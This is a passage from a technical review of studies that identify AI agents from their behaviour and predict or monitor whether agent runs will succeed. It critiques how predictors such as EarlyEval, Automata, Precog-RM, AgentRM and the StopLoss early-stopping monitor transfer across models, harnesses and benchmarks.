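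The final set contains 48 of the 107 wording features (45 percent) but only 31 of the 211 action features (15 percent). This may be because models are more consistent in how they write than in what they do, or because the action features depend on a language model's labels, which agreed poorly with a human annotator's. On 56 steps from eight trajectories, chance-corrected agreement was 0.30 overall, 0.22 for planning and slightly below zero for evaluation. The three tests can't detect this problem, because a labeller that always makes the same mistake produces a stable feature with a misleading name.

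The range of tasks is also narrower than the 12 types suggest. About half of the analysed runs (14,296) come from one benchmark, Terminal-Bench 2.0, in which agents work on a computer's command line. The study sorts this benchmark's tasks into six of the types, including science, security and software engineering. A correlation between science and security tasks may therefore be partly a correlation between two parts of the same benchmark.

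Zhao and colleagues checked how much their results depended on any single task type by removing each in turn and repeating the whole analysis. Of the 31 action features, 18 passed every time, as did 38 of the 48 wording features. Removing the science tasks changed the set of passing features most. This is good evidence that no single type produced the result, though each repeat kept eleven of the twelve types and so reused most of the original data.

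### Traits of models and success of runs

Many of the 79 features vary together across models. Factor analysis, which summarises such groups of features, reduced them to six factors. Two describe actions. Planful models state their next action at almost every step, and deliberate models analyse what they have just seen before they act. The other four describe wording. Talkative models write full sentences, responsible ones use words like "we" and "please", energetic ones describe their checks as they make them, and absolutist ones use many negations and words like "always".

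The two action factors hardly changed when the researchers removed any task type. The absolutist factor was the least stable and changed considerably without the software engineering tasks.

Only planfulness rose with success across models (*r* = 0.38). The responsible factor fell as success rose (−0.31), and the other four had no clear relation to it. Zhao and colleagues conclude that planfulness directly aids success, but they compared different models, and newer models are more planful (*r* = 0.42) and may succeed more for other reasons. The link between later first edits and success has the same weakness. The result is also somewhat uncertain because the researchers balanced successful and failed runs within each group where they could, which probably reduced the differences in success between models.

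A feature can reliably identify a model on every task without predicting which of that model's runs will succeed. If a feature had an ICC of 1, all runs of a given model would have the same value, so the feature would identify the model perfectly. Its within-task AUROC would be 0.5, because the model's failed and successful runs would all tie. Real features vary between runs, but none of the three tests checks whether that variation is related to success, and the discriminability test penalizes a feature for all variation within a model.

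### Recognising a model in another harness

Identifying a model from its behaviour is a useful test of stability because the right answer is known. In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) recorded 14 models as they searched Wikipedia and shopped on Amazon. Their classifier used only the clicks, scrolls, key presses and pauses that a website can observe. On complete recordings, it reached an average F1 score of about 0.75, compared with about 0.07 for guessing.

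The classifier performed almost at chance when it was trained on one harness and tested on another. One harness shows the model only screenshots, while the other also supplies the page's text, so the models received different information as well as different instructions. Training on both harnesses brought the F1 score back to between 0.74 and 0.81. The models' behaviour was still distinctive in each harness, but the classifier needed training data from each one to recognise it.

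Changing the prompt can also lower a classifier's performance within one harness. When Lugoloobi and colleagues instructed the models to follow a fixed browsing procedure on one set of shopping tasks, the classifier's F1 score fell from 0.917 to 0.443. Retraining on the new recordings raised it to 0.955. A classifier trained on a single set of tasks also did poorly on others, but training on several sets from the same website restored good results.

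These failures don't necessarily contradict the cross-task traits that Zhao and colleagues found. Zhao and colleagues removed each harness's average effect before comparing models, averaged over many runs, and required only a weak correlation. The browser classifier had to identify a model from a single session without correcting for the harness. Models could keep roughly the same order in a new harness while all their values shift, and that shift would be enough to make the classifier fail. *Who Is Behind the Harness?* (2026), which presents a method for identifying the model inside a coding agent, seems designed to handle this. It defines features the same way in every harness but fits the reference values and the classifier separately for each one. It also bases each identification on six runs instead of one.

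In *Agent Behavior Maps*, Fujikawa, Tamura and colleagues (2026) kept the harness fixed and changed the environment. They gave 100 openly available models the same 500 recorded runs from ALFWorld, a simulation of household chores, and computed how likely each model was to take each recorded action. Models that assign similar probabilities to the same actions are close together on the resulting map. The researchers then ran all the models and compared the sequences of actions the models took.

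In ALFWorld, a model's action sequences were closer to those of its five nearest neighbours than to those of other models by 0.88 standard deviations. The same neighbours also acted more alike in other environments, but the difference was smaller: 0.52 in TextWorld (text adventures), 0.38 in MiniWoB++ (small web tasks) and 0.26 in BFCL (function calling). After Fujikawa and colleagues controlled for success rate and model size, the ALFWorld figure was still 0.61, but the similarity in the other environments became weak, and on some measures it disappeared or reversed. Much of the similarity that carried over may therefore be due to models of similar size and ability acting alike.

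### Consistency within a task and across tasks

A model's average behaviour can be stable even if its individual runs differ greatly. In *Measuring Cross-Task Behavioral Consistency in Language Model Agents*, Banerjee and Raichura (2026) measured how alike a model's runs are with their Behavioral Consistency Metric (BCM). They used 9,191 software repair runs by six agents and described each run by 12 features, such as its length and its shares of file edits and errors.

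They first trained decision trees to predict success from these features, with an AUROC of 0.690. For each run they then computed SHAP values, which divide a prediction among the features that led to it. Each value gives the amount by which one feature raised or lowered the prediction from its average. A run thus becomes a list of 12 numbers, and BCM is the mean cosine similarity over all pairs of runs by the same agent:

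BCM = sum of the cosine similarities of all pairs / number of pairs.

Cosine similarity compares the direction of two lists of numbers and ignores their magnitude. Suppose there were only two features, length and errors. In one run, length raises the prediction by 0.4 and errors lower it by 0.2. A run with the values 0.8 and −0.4 has a similarity of 1 to the first, because both values are doubled. A run with −0.2 and −0.4 has a similarity of 0 to the first.

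Banerjee and Raichura calculated BCM across all of an agent's runs, and separately within each task the agent had attempted at least three times.

| Agent | Success rate | BCM, all runs | BCM, within task | Tasks with three or more attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 43% | 0.833 | 0.807 | 60 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 38% | 0.766 | 0.564 | 60 |
| GPT-4o | 25% | 0.814 | 0.897 | 4 |
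| Llama-405B | 26% | 0.071 | 0.348 | 100 |
| Llama-70B | 17% | 0.065 | 0.305 | 132 |
| Llama-8B | 15% | 0.086 | 0.319 | 261 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's runs were about as similar across different tasks as across repeated runs of the same task. Llama-405B's runs were moderately similar when it repeated a task and almost unrelated when the task changed. If this difference is real, someone who learns what a normal Llama-405B run looks like from a few tasks will be poorly prepared for the next one, even if repeated runs of those tasks look alike. The within-task figure for GPT-4o is weak evidence because it comes from only four tasks.

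There are good reasons to doubt the size of the gap between the Llama agents and the others. All three Llama agents ran in SWE-agent, so the harness may account for part of the gap. The gap also disappears when Banerjee and Raichura compare the 12 features directly, without SHAP values. All six agents then score between 0.28 and 0.54, in no clear order. Banerjee and Raichura acknowledge that the decision trees may have learned to recognise the agents, and they did not test other predictors or features.

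The method's reference point could also contribute. SHAP values measure departures from the average prediction, and the Llama agents supplied 5,191 of the 9,191 runs. The Llama runs may scatter around an average that they largely determine, while the other agents' runs may all depart from it in a similar direction. BCM would then partly depend on which agents are in the dataset.

The comparison covers only software repair, so "across tasks" here means across different bugs. Banerjee and Raichura point out that consistency does not guarantee quality, since an agent that fails the same way every time gets a perfect score for consistency.

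### Vocabulary richness

Thakur's *What 48,000 AI Agent Trajectories Reveal* looks for signals with a stable relation to success. The most stable is vocabulary richness, the number of different words in an agent's written reasoning divided by the total number of words. In one failed run, the agent wrote 2,195 words but used only 127 different ones. It repeatedly made nearly the same edit, got an error and declared that the changes looked good.

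Among 2,904 runs in SWE-agent, the quarter with the least varied vocabulary succeeded 10.7 percent of the time, and the quarter with the most varied succeeded 60.2 percent of the time. Part of this difference comes from length, because longer texts repeat more words and failed runs tend to be longer. When Thakur controlled for length, the difference in average vocabulary variety between successful and failed runs fell from 0.89 to 0.59 standard deviations (Cohen's *d*). If the variety scores are roughly normally distributed, this corresponds to a drop in AUROC from about 0.74 to 0.66.

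Thakur then tested seven combinations of model and harness, and successful runs had the richer vocabulary in all seven. The strength of the effect varied more than threefold, even within the harness OpenHands. There, the effect size *d* was 0.75 for Claude Opus 4.5, 0.67 for Kimi K2, 0.52 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 0.22 for GPT-5, which corresponds to an AUROC of only about 0.56. It was 0.69 for Claude 3.5 in SWE-agent, 0.71 for DeepSeek-V3 and 0.64 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in Sonar.

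The length artefact probably affects some of the seven values too, since Thakur reports the correction only for the pooled SWE-agent runs. The comparisons also mix tasks of different difficulty, so the consistent signs across seven combinations could mean either that vocabulary richness reflects progress or that every agent writes longer, more repetitive text on hard tasks.

Three other signals looked promising in SWE-agent. Failed runs tended to have errors that persisted or increased towards the end, more hedging phrases such as "maybe" and "not sure", and more returns to the same files without any changes in between. Under OpenHands, these signals were inconsistent or close to zero. Thakur attributes this to SWE-agent having the model write out its reasoning at every step, whereas OpenHands relies more on structured tool calls and leaves less text to analyse.

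This is plausible for hedging, which exists only in text, but it is less obvious why returns to the same file should depend on how much the model writes. None of the seven combinations used the same model in both harnesses, so differences between the models could also be responsible. A fair test would run one model in both harnesses on the same tasks.

### Behaviours of command-line agents

Repeated actions are easier to compare between harnesses than repeated words, because an agent that writes little still has to issue commands. *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (Yao, Pang and colleagues, 2026) defines 12 features of an agent's actions using fixed rules and no language model. One is the share of commands that nearly duplicate an earlier command. Another is whether the agent inspected anything in the last three commands before it declared the task finished.

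The study used these features to predict success on four benchmarks of command-line tasks. The agent was a small model trained first on example trajectories and then by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful runs. A predictor using all 12 features had an AUROC of 0.64 before reinforcement learning and 0.74 after. A predictor based on which of 60 skills (such as installing a package or running tests) appeared in a run scored between 0.48 and 0.56.

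The single features that best predicted success were the check before finishing (0.632), repetition (0.631) and the variety of commands (0.615). Whether the agent's first command was an inspection (0.524) and the share of commands that produced errors (0.535) predicted little. The rules and tasks stayed the same, so the change from 0.64 to 0.74 after reinforcement learning suggests that further training can alter how well an agent's behaviour predicts success.

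The AUROC of 0.74 doesn't show how well the predictor would do on a new benchmark. Yao and colleagues used five-fold cross-validation, which divides the runs into five groups and tests a predictor on each group after training it on the other four. They don't mention keeping all runs from one benchmark in the same group, so the predictor had presumably been trained on runs from all four benchmarks before each test.

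Differences between the benchmarks may even have helped it, because the final version of the agent solved 9.7 percent of tasks on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and 23.0 percent on Terminal-Bench-Pro. Features that differ between the two could predict success partly by separating the harder benchmark from the easier one. However, the skills predictor was also given each task's category and still scored close to chance, so at least the broad categories aren't much help in predicting difficulty.

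There is better evidence that the behaviours themselves carry over between kinds of command-line work. In a separate experiment, Yao and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train an agent only on debugging and system administration tasks, and its behaviour also changed on the six other kinds of task, including data processing and security. Its overall solve rate on held-out tasks rose from 32.3 to 49.2 percent, compared with 53.9 percent after training on all eight kinds.

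Repetition is the most promising of these signals, because Thakur's stuck agents also repeat their wording. But it may only become informative late in a run, since an agent needs time to get into a loop. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues included repetition in their early predictors, which barely beat guessing within a task.

Yao and colleagues also tested whether changing the two best signals would improve the agent. In one training run they rewarded it for checking its work before finishing, and in another they penalised it for repeating itself. Both behaviours changed as intended, but only the penalty for repetition noticeably raised benchmark scores, even though checking before finishing was the best single predictor of success.

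## How trained outcome predictors perform on benchmarks they have not seen

Researchers can run a trained predictor on a new benchmark's trajectories without changing the weights it learned for each feature. Or they can keep only the features, the type of model and the training procedure, and fit new weights to labelled runs from the new benchmark.

Predicting outcomes well on a new benchmark is much easier with a refitted predictor than with a reused one. If long runs tend to fail on one benchmark and succeed on another, a predictor refitted to each will use length correctly on both, while one trained on the first and reused on the second will wrongly treat length as a sign of failure. Good results from refitting therefore show that the features are informative on both benchmarks, but not that they relate to success in the same way.

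### EarlyEval: the same recipe, refitted

Shi and colleagues tested EarlyEval on three benchmarks and refitted it for each. On SWE-bench Verified, it computes 517 features after every step. Of these, 115 describe the agent's behaviour, such as how long ago it last edited a file, and 320 summarise the text of the task, the actions and the feedback. The other 82 draw on the reference solution, for example by counting how many of its files the agent has touched. TerminalBench (command-line work) and Toolathlon (tool use) have no published reference solutions, so EarlyEval omits those features for them.

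For training, EarlyEval cuts off each past run after every step and labels each partial run with the full run's final outcome. One classifier learns to recognise successes and another failures. EarlyEval then uses held-back runs to convert the classifiers' scores into probabilities. If either probability reaches the threshold during a new run, EarlyEval stops the run and records the corresponding outcome as its prediction. Otherwise, it uses the benchmark's result.

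The test holds out one agent at a time. SWE-bench Verified has 16 agents and Toolathlon has 22. Within each of these benchmarks, all agents use the same harness, so a held-out agent is new only in its model. TerminalBench has 37 combinations of model and harness. Shi and colleagues ran the test twice there, once removing every run by the held-out agent's model from the training data and once removing every run in its harness.

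The table shows each classifier's precision at a threshold of 0.85 and, in brackets, the share of all runs it stopped.

| Benchmark | Success predictions | Failure predictions |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 90.9% (42.1%) | 90.8% (24.2%) |
| TerminalBench, unseen model | 81.8% (3.4%) | 88.0% (26.8%) |
| TerminalBench, unseen harness | 69.0% (6.2%) | 91.8% (11.2%) |
| Toolathlon | 81.8% (0.3%) | 93.9% (36.6%) |

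Failure predictions are about as precise on the other two benchmarks as on SWE-bench. Success predictions are less precise on those two benchmarks and also become rare. On Toolathlon, they cover 0.3 percent of runs, or about 20, and practically none at a threshold of 0.90.

These tests hold out agents but not tasks. When EarlyEval predicts how a new agent will do on a bug in SWE-bench Verified, its training data already include other agents' attempts at that bug and their outcomes, so it can learn which bugs are hard. In the re-test described earlier, its predictions beat guessing even before the agent had acted, but only when comparing attempts at different tasks, which suggests that it uses differences in difficulty.

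Shi and colleagues' experiments with removing features don't settle how much recognising familiar tasks contributes to the classifiers' performance. At a threshold of 0.95, the full version stops 34.8 percent of runs with 95.0 percent accuracy. The version without text features does almost equally well, stopping 35.9 percent with 94.5 percent accuracy. But the behavioural features include the length of the task description, which is the same in every attempt at a task, and the reference features include the size of the correct patch. Either could help the classifiers recognise a task they have seen before.

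The type of classifier also matters. When Shi and colleagues replaced EarlyEval's decision trees with a logistic regression on the same features, EarlyEval correctly predicted the outcomes of only 43.8 percent of the runs it stopped.

A predictor's knowledge of the tasks is an advantage for a team that repeatedly tests new agents on an established benchmark. At EarlyEval's recommended thresholds, the ranking of agents stayed close to the ranking from complete runs (rank correlations of 0.959 to 0.994). But a new benchmark has no past runs to learn from, and Shi and colleagues state that EarlyEval is not meant for that case.

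### What the base rate of failure explains

Failure predictions are more likely to be right where most runs fail. The relation is easiest to see in odds:

odds of failure among flagged runs = odds of failure among all runs × (share of failed runs flagged ÷ share of successful runs flagged).

The part in brackets measures how well the classifier separates failures from successes. The odds of failure among all runs depend only on the benchmark and its agents.

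Shi and colleagues don't report how often agents failed, but their results give a rough range for each benchmark. On Toolathlon at a threshold of 0.75, EarlyEval predicted failure for 50.0 percent of runs, and 89.6 percent of those predictions were correct. So at least about 45 percent of all runs failed and at least about 5 percent succeeded. By the same calculation, the failure rate was between about 25 and 56 percent on SWE-bench Verified and between about 31 and 91 percent on TerminalBench.

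Within these limits, the base rate could explain much of why failure predictions were right more often than success predictions. On TerminalBench with an unseen harness, 91.8 percent of failure predictions were right (odds of about 11 to 1), compared with 69.0 percent of success predictions (about 2.2 to 1). If 69 percent of all runs failed, the odds before any prediction would be 2.2 to 1 for failure and 1 to 2.2 for success. Both classifiers would then have improved the odds about fivefold, so the gap could arise even if they were equally good.

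The scarcity of confident success predictions on Toolathlon may have the same cause. If few runs succeed, a well-calibrated classifier should rarely give a partial run a 90 percent probability of success.

The base rate can't be the whole explanation, though. At a threshold of 0.90 on Toolathlon, 96.6 percent of failure predictions were right, slightly more than the highest possible failure rate of 95 percent. If only 60 percent of runs failed, the classifier was very good. The published figures don't show whether the actual failure rate was closer to 60 or 95 percent.

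The base rate also cannot explain why success predictions degrade more with an unseen harness than with an unseen model, since both tests use the same TerminalBench runs. Shi and colleagues' explanation is that the harness sets the rhythm of actions and feedback, which the behavioural features describe, while a new model leaves it largely intact.

However, comparing the two tests at the same threshold exaggerates the difference, because the success classifier reached 0.85 on nearly twice as many runs with an unseen harness as with an unseen model. At a threshold of 0.90, it stopped 2.8 percent of the unseen-harness runs with a precision of 77.0 percent, only about five points below the unseen-model result for a similar number of runs. Failure predictions were about equally precise in both tests when the classifier stopped similar numbers of runs. A new harness therefore seems to distort the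 classifiers' confidence more than their ability to rank runs. Removing a harness from the training data may also remove much of a model's data, because some harnesses, such as Codex and Claude Code, come from the makers of particular models.

### Automata: moving a fitted predictor between datasets

*Automata from Agent Traces* (Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) introduces the predictor Automata, which barely beat guessing within a task when rebuilt and given only the first turn. The predictor first turns each message of a run into a symbol, usually the name of the tool the agent called. A short run might become *user, search, edit, search, execute*.

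The method combines many such sequences into a state machine with one state for each symbol and one for the start. It draws an arrow from one state to another if the second symbol ever came directly after the first. In the example, *search* leads to *edit* and *edit* leads back to *search*, which creates a loop. The method then drops any arrow whose transition occurred only once in all the runs, unless that arrow is the only way out of its state. The machines for twelve datasets have between 7 and 43 states.

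The probability of the next symbol comes from how often runs followed each arrow. A run's surprise at a step is −log₂ of that probability, so a probability of one half gives a surprise of 1 and one sixteenth gives 4. Decision trees then predict failure from measures of surprise and features of each state, such as how often the run visited it and how many errors occurred there. With a separate machine and classifier for each dataset, the AUROC on held-out runs ranged from 0.703 on SWE-smith to 0.941 on the telecom part of τ²-bench.

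These results again come from refitting. Cho and colleagues also applied classifiers fitted on one collection of coding runs to a second collection. They compared their features with simpler statistics of the same runs.

| Trained on | Features | AUROC on SWE-smith | AUROC on SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-smith | State machine | 0.681 | 0.715 |
| SWE-smith | Simple statistics | 0.694 | 0.683 |
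| SWE-agent | State machine | 0.648 | 0.780 |
| SWE-agent | Simple statistics | 0.682 | 0.720 |

When moved to the other dataset, the state-machine features drop from 0.681 to 0.648 on SWE-smith and from 0.780 to 0.715 on SWE-agent. The simple statistics drop less in both cases, and on SWE-smith they end up higher than the state-machine features.

In a further test, Cho and colleagues added the airline and retail parts of τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, then trained on three datasets at a time and tested on the one left out. The AUROC was 0.682 on SWE-smith and 0.765 on SWE-agent, almost as high as when they trained and tested on the same dataset. They conclude that their features capture "domain-invariant failure signatures".

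Both datasets with a reported score contain coding runs, and in each case the training data included the other coding dataset. There is no score for a classifier trained only on code and tested on customer service, or the other way round. The two coding datasets differ in failure rate (25 percent of runs in SWE-smith and 84 percent in SWE-agent) and in the names of their tools, so the result is evidence of transfer within coding.

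Scores were 0.034 higher on SWE-smith and 0.050 higher on SWE-agent when the training data included the customer-service runs, which is the best support for the broader conclusion. However, these figures come from separate experiments, and more training data of any kind might help a little.

Cho and colleagues counted how often runs returned to an earlier state. Failed runs had 2.17 times as many of these loops as successful ones in SWE-agent and 1.39 times as many in SWE-smith, but only 0.65 times as many on WebArena, a web-browsing benchmark, and 0.75 times as many on the desktop tasks of AgentNet. Cho and colleagues suggest that looping on the web reflects productive exploration. When used to predict failure, the number of loops has an AUROC of 0.665 on SWE-agent and 0.289 on WebArena. A classifier that had learned from coding tasks to treat loops as a sign of failure would therefore be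 misled by that feature on WebArena.

Changing the model while keeping the same tasks reduced classifier performance less than the reversal on WebArena would. Four models attempted the same τ²-bench tasks, and classifiers trained on one model's runs had an average AUROC of 0.877 on that model and 0.786 on the other three. The drop was largest for airline tasks (0.926 to 0.773) and smallest for telecom (0.956 to 0.905). Some of the performance that carried over may reflect the difficulty of the shared tasks, since these figures pool runs of different tasks.

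The base rate also matters in judging Cho and colleagues' live monitor, which flags runs by simple rules, such as a high rate of loops, with thresholds learned separately for each dataset. On SWE-agent, 85.9 percent of flagged runs failed, compared with 84.3 percent of all runs. The monitor's F1 score was 0.904, slightly lower than the 0.914 that flagging every run would give. Its flags were somewhat more informative on airline tasks, where flagged runs failed at 1.27 times the base rate. On SWE-smith, they were no better than random.

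### Divergent Paths: new models and new benchmarks

*Divergent Paths* (Gill, Gogia and Guzmán, 2026) reports a broader test, with three models on three benchmarks: τ²-bench, the function-calling benchmark BFCL, and AgentClinic, in which an agent questions a simulated patient and makes a diagnosis. The researchers kept tasks that a model sometimes solved and sometimes failed, and collected 50 runs of each.

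Their predictor, Precog-RM, needs some labelled runs of every task it is used on. A text encoder first turns each action and each result into a list of numbers. A small neural network then condenses the whole run into a single point. Precog-RM averages the points of four successful runs of the task and, separately, those of four failed ones. If a new run lies at distance *a* from the success average and *b* from the failure average, then

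probability of success = e^(−a) / (e^(−a) + e^(−b)).

A run at distance 1 from the success average and 2 from the failure average gets a 0.73 probability of success. Training repeats this on many tasks and adjusts the network to move successful and failed runs of the same task further apart.

Gill and colleagues report that Precog-RM reaches a within-task AUROC of 0.923 on new τ²-bench tasks, far above the figures for coding monitors. Unlike those monitors, it receives complete runs, along with eight other attempts at the same task labelled with their outcomes. In a customer-service task, those attempts may reveal which change to the customer's booking was correct.

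To test transfer to a new model, the researchers trained the network on runs by some models and tested it on runs by another. The average AUROC on an unseen model was 0.795 after training on one model and 0.835 after training on two, compared with about 0.86 for models that were in the training data. The eight labelled runs still came from the model under test, so only the network's training excluded that model.

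Part of the gain may come from training on more tasks, although Gill and colleagues attribute it to the variety of models alone because all models attempted the same tasks. For each model, they trained only on tasks with at least eight successes and eight failures by that model. On BFCL, this left 36 tasks for GPT-5-mini and 93 for DeepSeek-V3.2, so adding DeepSeek's data to GPT-5-mini's also adds at least 57 tasks.

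The appendix reports the same kind of test for benchmarks. In the table, bold marks benchmarks absent from the training data. The last row shows the same network with random weights and no training, though it still receives the eight labelled runs.

| Trained on | τ²-bench | BFCL | AgentClinic |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench | 0.923 | **0.745** | **0.619** |
| BFCL | **0.763** | 0.879 | **0.617** |
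| AgentClinic | **0.796** | **0.777** | 0.793 |
| τ²-bench and BFCL | 0.919 | 0.872 | **0.623** |
| τ²-bench and AgentClinic | 0.915 | **0.763** | 0.793 |
| BFCL and AgentClinic | **0.816** | 0.869 | 0.798 |
| All three | 0.908 | 0.870 | 0.789 |
| Nothing | 0.829 | 0.807 | 0.678 |

All nine bold figures are lower than the untrained network's figure in the same column, by between 0.013 and 0.066. The labelled runs therefore account for all of the 0.816 on an unseen benchmark, and the training did some harm. Without the last row for comparison, that score would look like successful transfer. Training does help on unseen models. The untrained network averages 0.771 across the three benchmarks, and training on one other model improves on this slightly, while training on two improves on it clearly.

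Longer training makes predictions on unseen benchmarks worse. In a smaller experiment, Gill and colleagues trained a predictor only on τ²-bench runs by one model and tested it on the other two benchmarks. Its AUROC fell from 0.740 with no training to 0.716 after 800 rounds, 0.687 after 4,000 and 0.661 after 8,000. Each figure comes from a single training run, but the decline is steady. On new τ²-bench tasks, however, the AUROC rose from 0.826 without training to 0.906 after 4,000 rounds. The researchers think that training on other benchmarks overwrites useful structure in the encoder's output, which an untrained predictor's random weights leave in place.

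Including the target benchmark in the training data solves the problem. The network trained on all three benchmarks is at most 0.015 worse on each than the network trained specifically for that benchmark.

AgentClinic's figures are lower for a separate reason, which is that the same conversation can lead to both right and wrong diagnoses. When Gill and colleagues had the models repeat only the final diagnosis ten times from the same conversation, 17 to 34 percent of conversations produced a real mixture of right and wrong answers. They estimate that this limits any predictor that reads only the conversation to an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.95, or 0.99 for the newer GPT-5.6 Terra. An AUROC can therefore be lower on a new benchmark because the run determines less of the outcome.

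The researchers also used Precog-RM to stop runs early while training a small model, Qwen3-8B, on τ²-bench retail tasks. The first labelled runs came from a larger Qwen model. In one configuration, stopping runs early cut the computation used for training by 47.3 percent. The small model's success rate rose from 20.8 percent to 31.9 percent, compared with 35.0 percent when all runs finished. So labelled runs from one model can be useful for another, at least when the benchmark stays the same.

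### AgentRM: choosing among attempts at one task

An outcome predictor can also select which of an agent's several attempts at a task to submit, by choosing the one with the highest score. This tests something different from pooled prediction because all the attempts are at the same task, so its difficulty affects them equally.

Suppose a predictor gives the successful and failed attempts at an easy task scores of 0.9 and 0.8, and those at a hard task 0.3 and 0.2. It picks the right attempt both times, but its pooled AUROC is only 0.75 because the failed attempt at the easy task outranks the successful attempt at the hard one. The difficulty oracle described earlier has a high pooled AUROC but would choose between attempts at the same task no better than chance. Selection also needs no threshold, so it doesn't matter if all scores are too high on a new benchmark.

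The possible gain depends on how often the agent already succeeds on the benchmark. A perfect selector picks a successful attempt whenever there is one. Given five independent attempts at a task, it would raise a 50 percent success rate to 97 percent and a 10 percent rate to 41 percent.

Xia, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *AgentRM*, trained an 8-billion-parameter language model to score runs in this way. For each training task, they explored many branching continuations and valued each intermediate state at roughly the average reward of the runs that passed through it. They trained the model to predict these values on three benchmarks, covering online shopping, household chores and science experiments, then used it on those three and six others. The agent was Llama 3 8B throughout.

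The table compares a single run, in which the agent always takes its most likely action, with the run that an untrained LLM judge or AgentRM picked as the best of five. Scores are percentages of tasks solved or of progress made.

| Benchmark | In training? | Single run | Judge's choice | AgentRM's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop (web) | Yes | 57.8 | 55.6 | 62.4 |
| ALFWorld (household) | Yes | 51.1 | 59.0 | 67.7 |
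| SciWorld (household) | Yes | 48.5 | 29.3 | 50.1 |
| BabyAI (household) | No | 52.1 | 58.3 | 70.6 |
| Jericho (text game) | No | 22.5 | 20.3 | 30.0 |
| PDDL (text game) | No | 37.7 | 22.9 | 33.3 |
| Maze (text game) | No | 52.0 | 72.0 | 80.0 |
| ToolQuery (tools) | No | 76.1 | 83.1 | 82.1 |
| ToolOperation (tools) | No | 41.6 | 41.9 | 43.9 |

("Household" here stands for all tasks in simulated physical surroundings.)

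AgentRM beats the single run on five of the six unseen benchmarks. The judge is a fairer comparison than the single run because it also selects from five sampled runs. On Maze, AgentRM gains 28 points over the single run and the judge gains 20. All the Maze scores are multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 test mazes, so the 8-point difference between AgentRM and the judge would be two mazes. On PDDL, both selectors do worse than the single run, perhaps because the sampled runs were worse, but AgentRM still beats the judge by about 10 points. Its lead over the judge is similar on BabyAI and Jericho, though Xia and colleagues point out that BabyAI resembles two of the training benchmarks.

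How well the training carries over also depends on the training benchmark. In a preliminary experiment, Xia and colleagues trained on one benchmark at a time. Training on WebShop improved results on SciWorld by 16.3 points, slightly more than training on SciWorld itself (14.4). Training on ALFWorld did not change results on SciWorld and lowered results on WebShop by 2.1 points. Successful transfer from one benchmark to another is therefore weak evidence that training will transfer to a third, or even between the same two in the opposite direction.

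AgentRM's results look more encouraging than Precog-RM's, and AgentRM needs no labelled runs of the new task. It also starts from a pretrained language model, whereas Precog-RM trains a small network from random weights. But the two studies' results differ less on similar tasks. Two of Precog-RM's three benchmarks, τ²-bench and BFCL, test tool use. AgentRM also has two tool-use benchmarks, and it scores 1.0 point below the untrained judge on one and 2.0 points above it on the other.

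## Why a threshold set on one benchmark can fail on another

Choosing the best of several attempts requires only ranking them, but a monitor that stops runs or alerts a reviewer also needs a threshold. How Liang and colleagues built and tested StopLoss helps explain why its fixed threshold stopped many more successful runs on SWE-bench Pro than on SWE-bench Verified.

### How StopLoss gets its threshold

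Liang and colleagues trained StopLoss on GPT models' runs on 4,867 SWE-rebench tasks. They took 61,315 windows from these runs, each containing up to three consecutive actions, their results and the step number. They labeled every window from a failed run ABORT. They labeled windows from successful runs CONTINUE, or DELIVER in the last two steps. The labels are crude, since a sensible early step counts as ABORT if the run fails much later.

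Liang and colleagues fine-tuned a language model with 7 billion parameters to answer each window with its label. In use, the model doesn't write an answer. If *a*, *c* and *d* are the raw scores it assigns to ABORT, CONTINUE and DELIVER, then

failure score = e^a / (e^a + e^c + e^d).

The main version of StopLoss averages this score over five fine-tuned models. It checks a run after steps 5, 8, 11 and so on, and stops it the first time the average reaches the threshold.

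A single high score can make the monitor stop a successful run, so only the highest score in each run matters for calibration. Liang and colleagues had 90 successful GPT runs on SWE-rebench tasks held out of training. Their 5 percent target allows the monitor to stop four of them, so they set the threshold at 0.876, just above the fifth-highest of the 90 maximum scores.

### The same thresholds on SWE-bench Verified and Pro

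The next test used runs by GPT-5.6 Luna. The table also includes two versions of StopLoss built on other base models and three GPT models used as LLM judges. Each monitor has its own threshold, set on the same 90 runs. AUROC here compares only windows at which the agent had spent similar amounts, so a monitor's ability to detect that a run is already long does little to raise its AUROC.

| Monitor | AUROC, Verified / Pro | Successes stopped, Verified / Pro | Failures stopped, Verified / Pro |
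|---|---|---|---|
| StopLoss, main version | 0.622 / 0.614 | 1.0% / 27.8% | 5.0% / 43.5% |
| StopLoss on Qwen3-8B | 0.605 / 0.621 | 2.3% / 16.0% | 5.0% / 37.7% |
| StopLoss on Qwen2.5-Coder | 0.612 / 0.620 | 1.0% / 25.7% | 5.9% / 50.7% |
| Judge: GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.633 / 0.657 | 8.2% / 13.2% | 20.2% / 29.0% |
| Judge: GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.623 / 0.651 | 10.5% / 20.8% | 24.4% / 27.5% |
| Judge: GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.600 / 0.639 | 9.2% / 12.5% | 14.3% / 14.5% |

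All six monitors stopped more than twice the intended share of successes on Pro, so the problem isn't specific to StopLoss. The small calibration set also can't explain why the main version stopped 27.8 percent. Four of the 90 calibration runs were above the threshold, so the true rate for similar runs is very likely below about 10 percent.

The main version stopped 40 of 144 successes and 30 of 69 failures on Pro, compared with 3 of 306 successes and 6 of 119 failures on Verified. Both rates were higher on Pro, as one would expect if scores are generally higher there. The threshold failed on Verified too, but because it was so strict that the monitor stopped almost nothing.

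Liang and colleagues reset the threshold for Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 74 of its successful runs, about two thirds from Verified and the rest from Pro. On Verified, StopLoss then stopped none of Claude's failures and none of its 326 successes. On Pro, it stopped 21 of 106 failures and 9 of 107 successes (8.4 percent). Nine runs are too few to show that the true rate of stopped successes on Pro is above 5 percent. But the rate for both benchmarks together is 2.1 percent, so a team that checked only the combined figure would not notice a problem on Pro.

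### Why each solved task still cost less on Pro

Let *g* be the share of the agent's running costs that stopping avoids, *m* the cost of monitoring as a share of the same total, and *r* the share of successes that the monitor stops. Then

new cost per solved task / old cost per solved task = (1 − *g* + *m*) / (1 − *r*).

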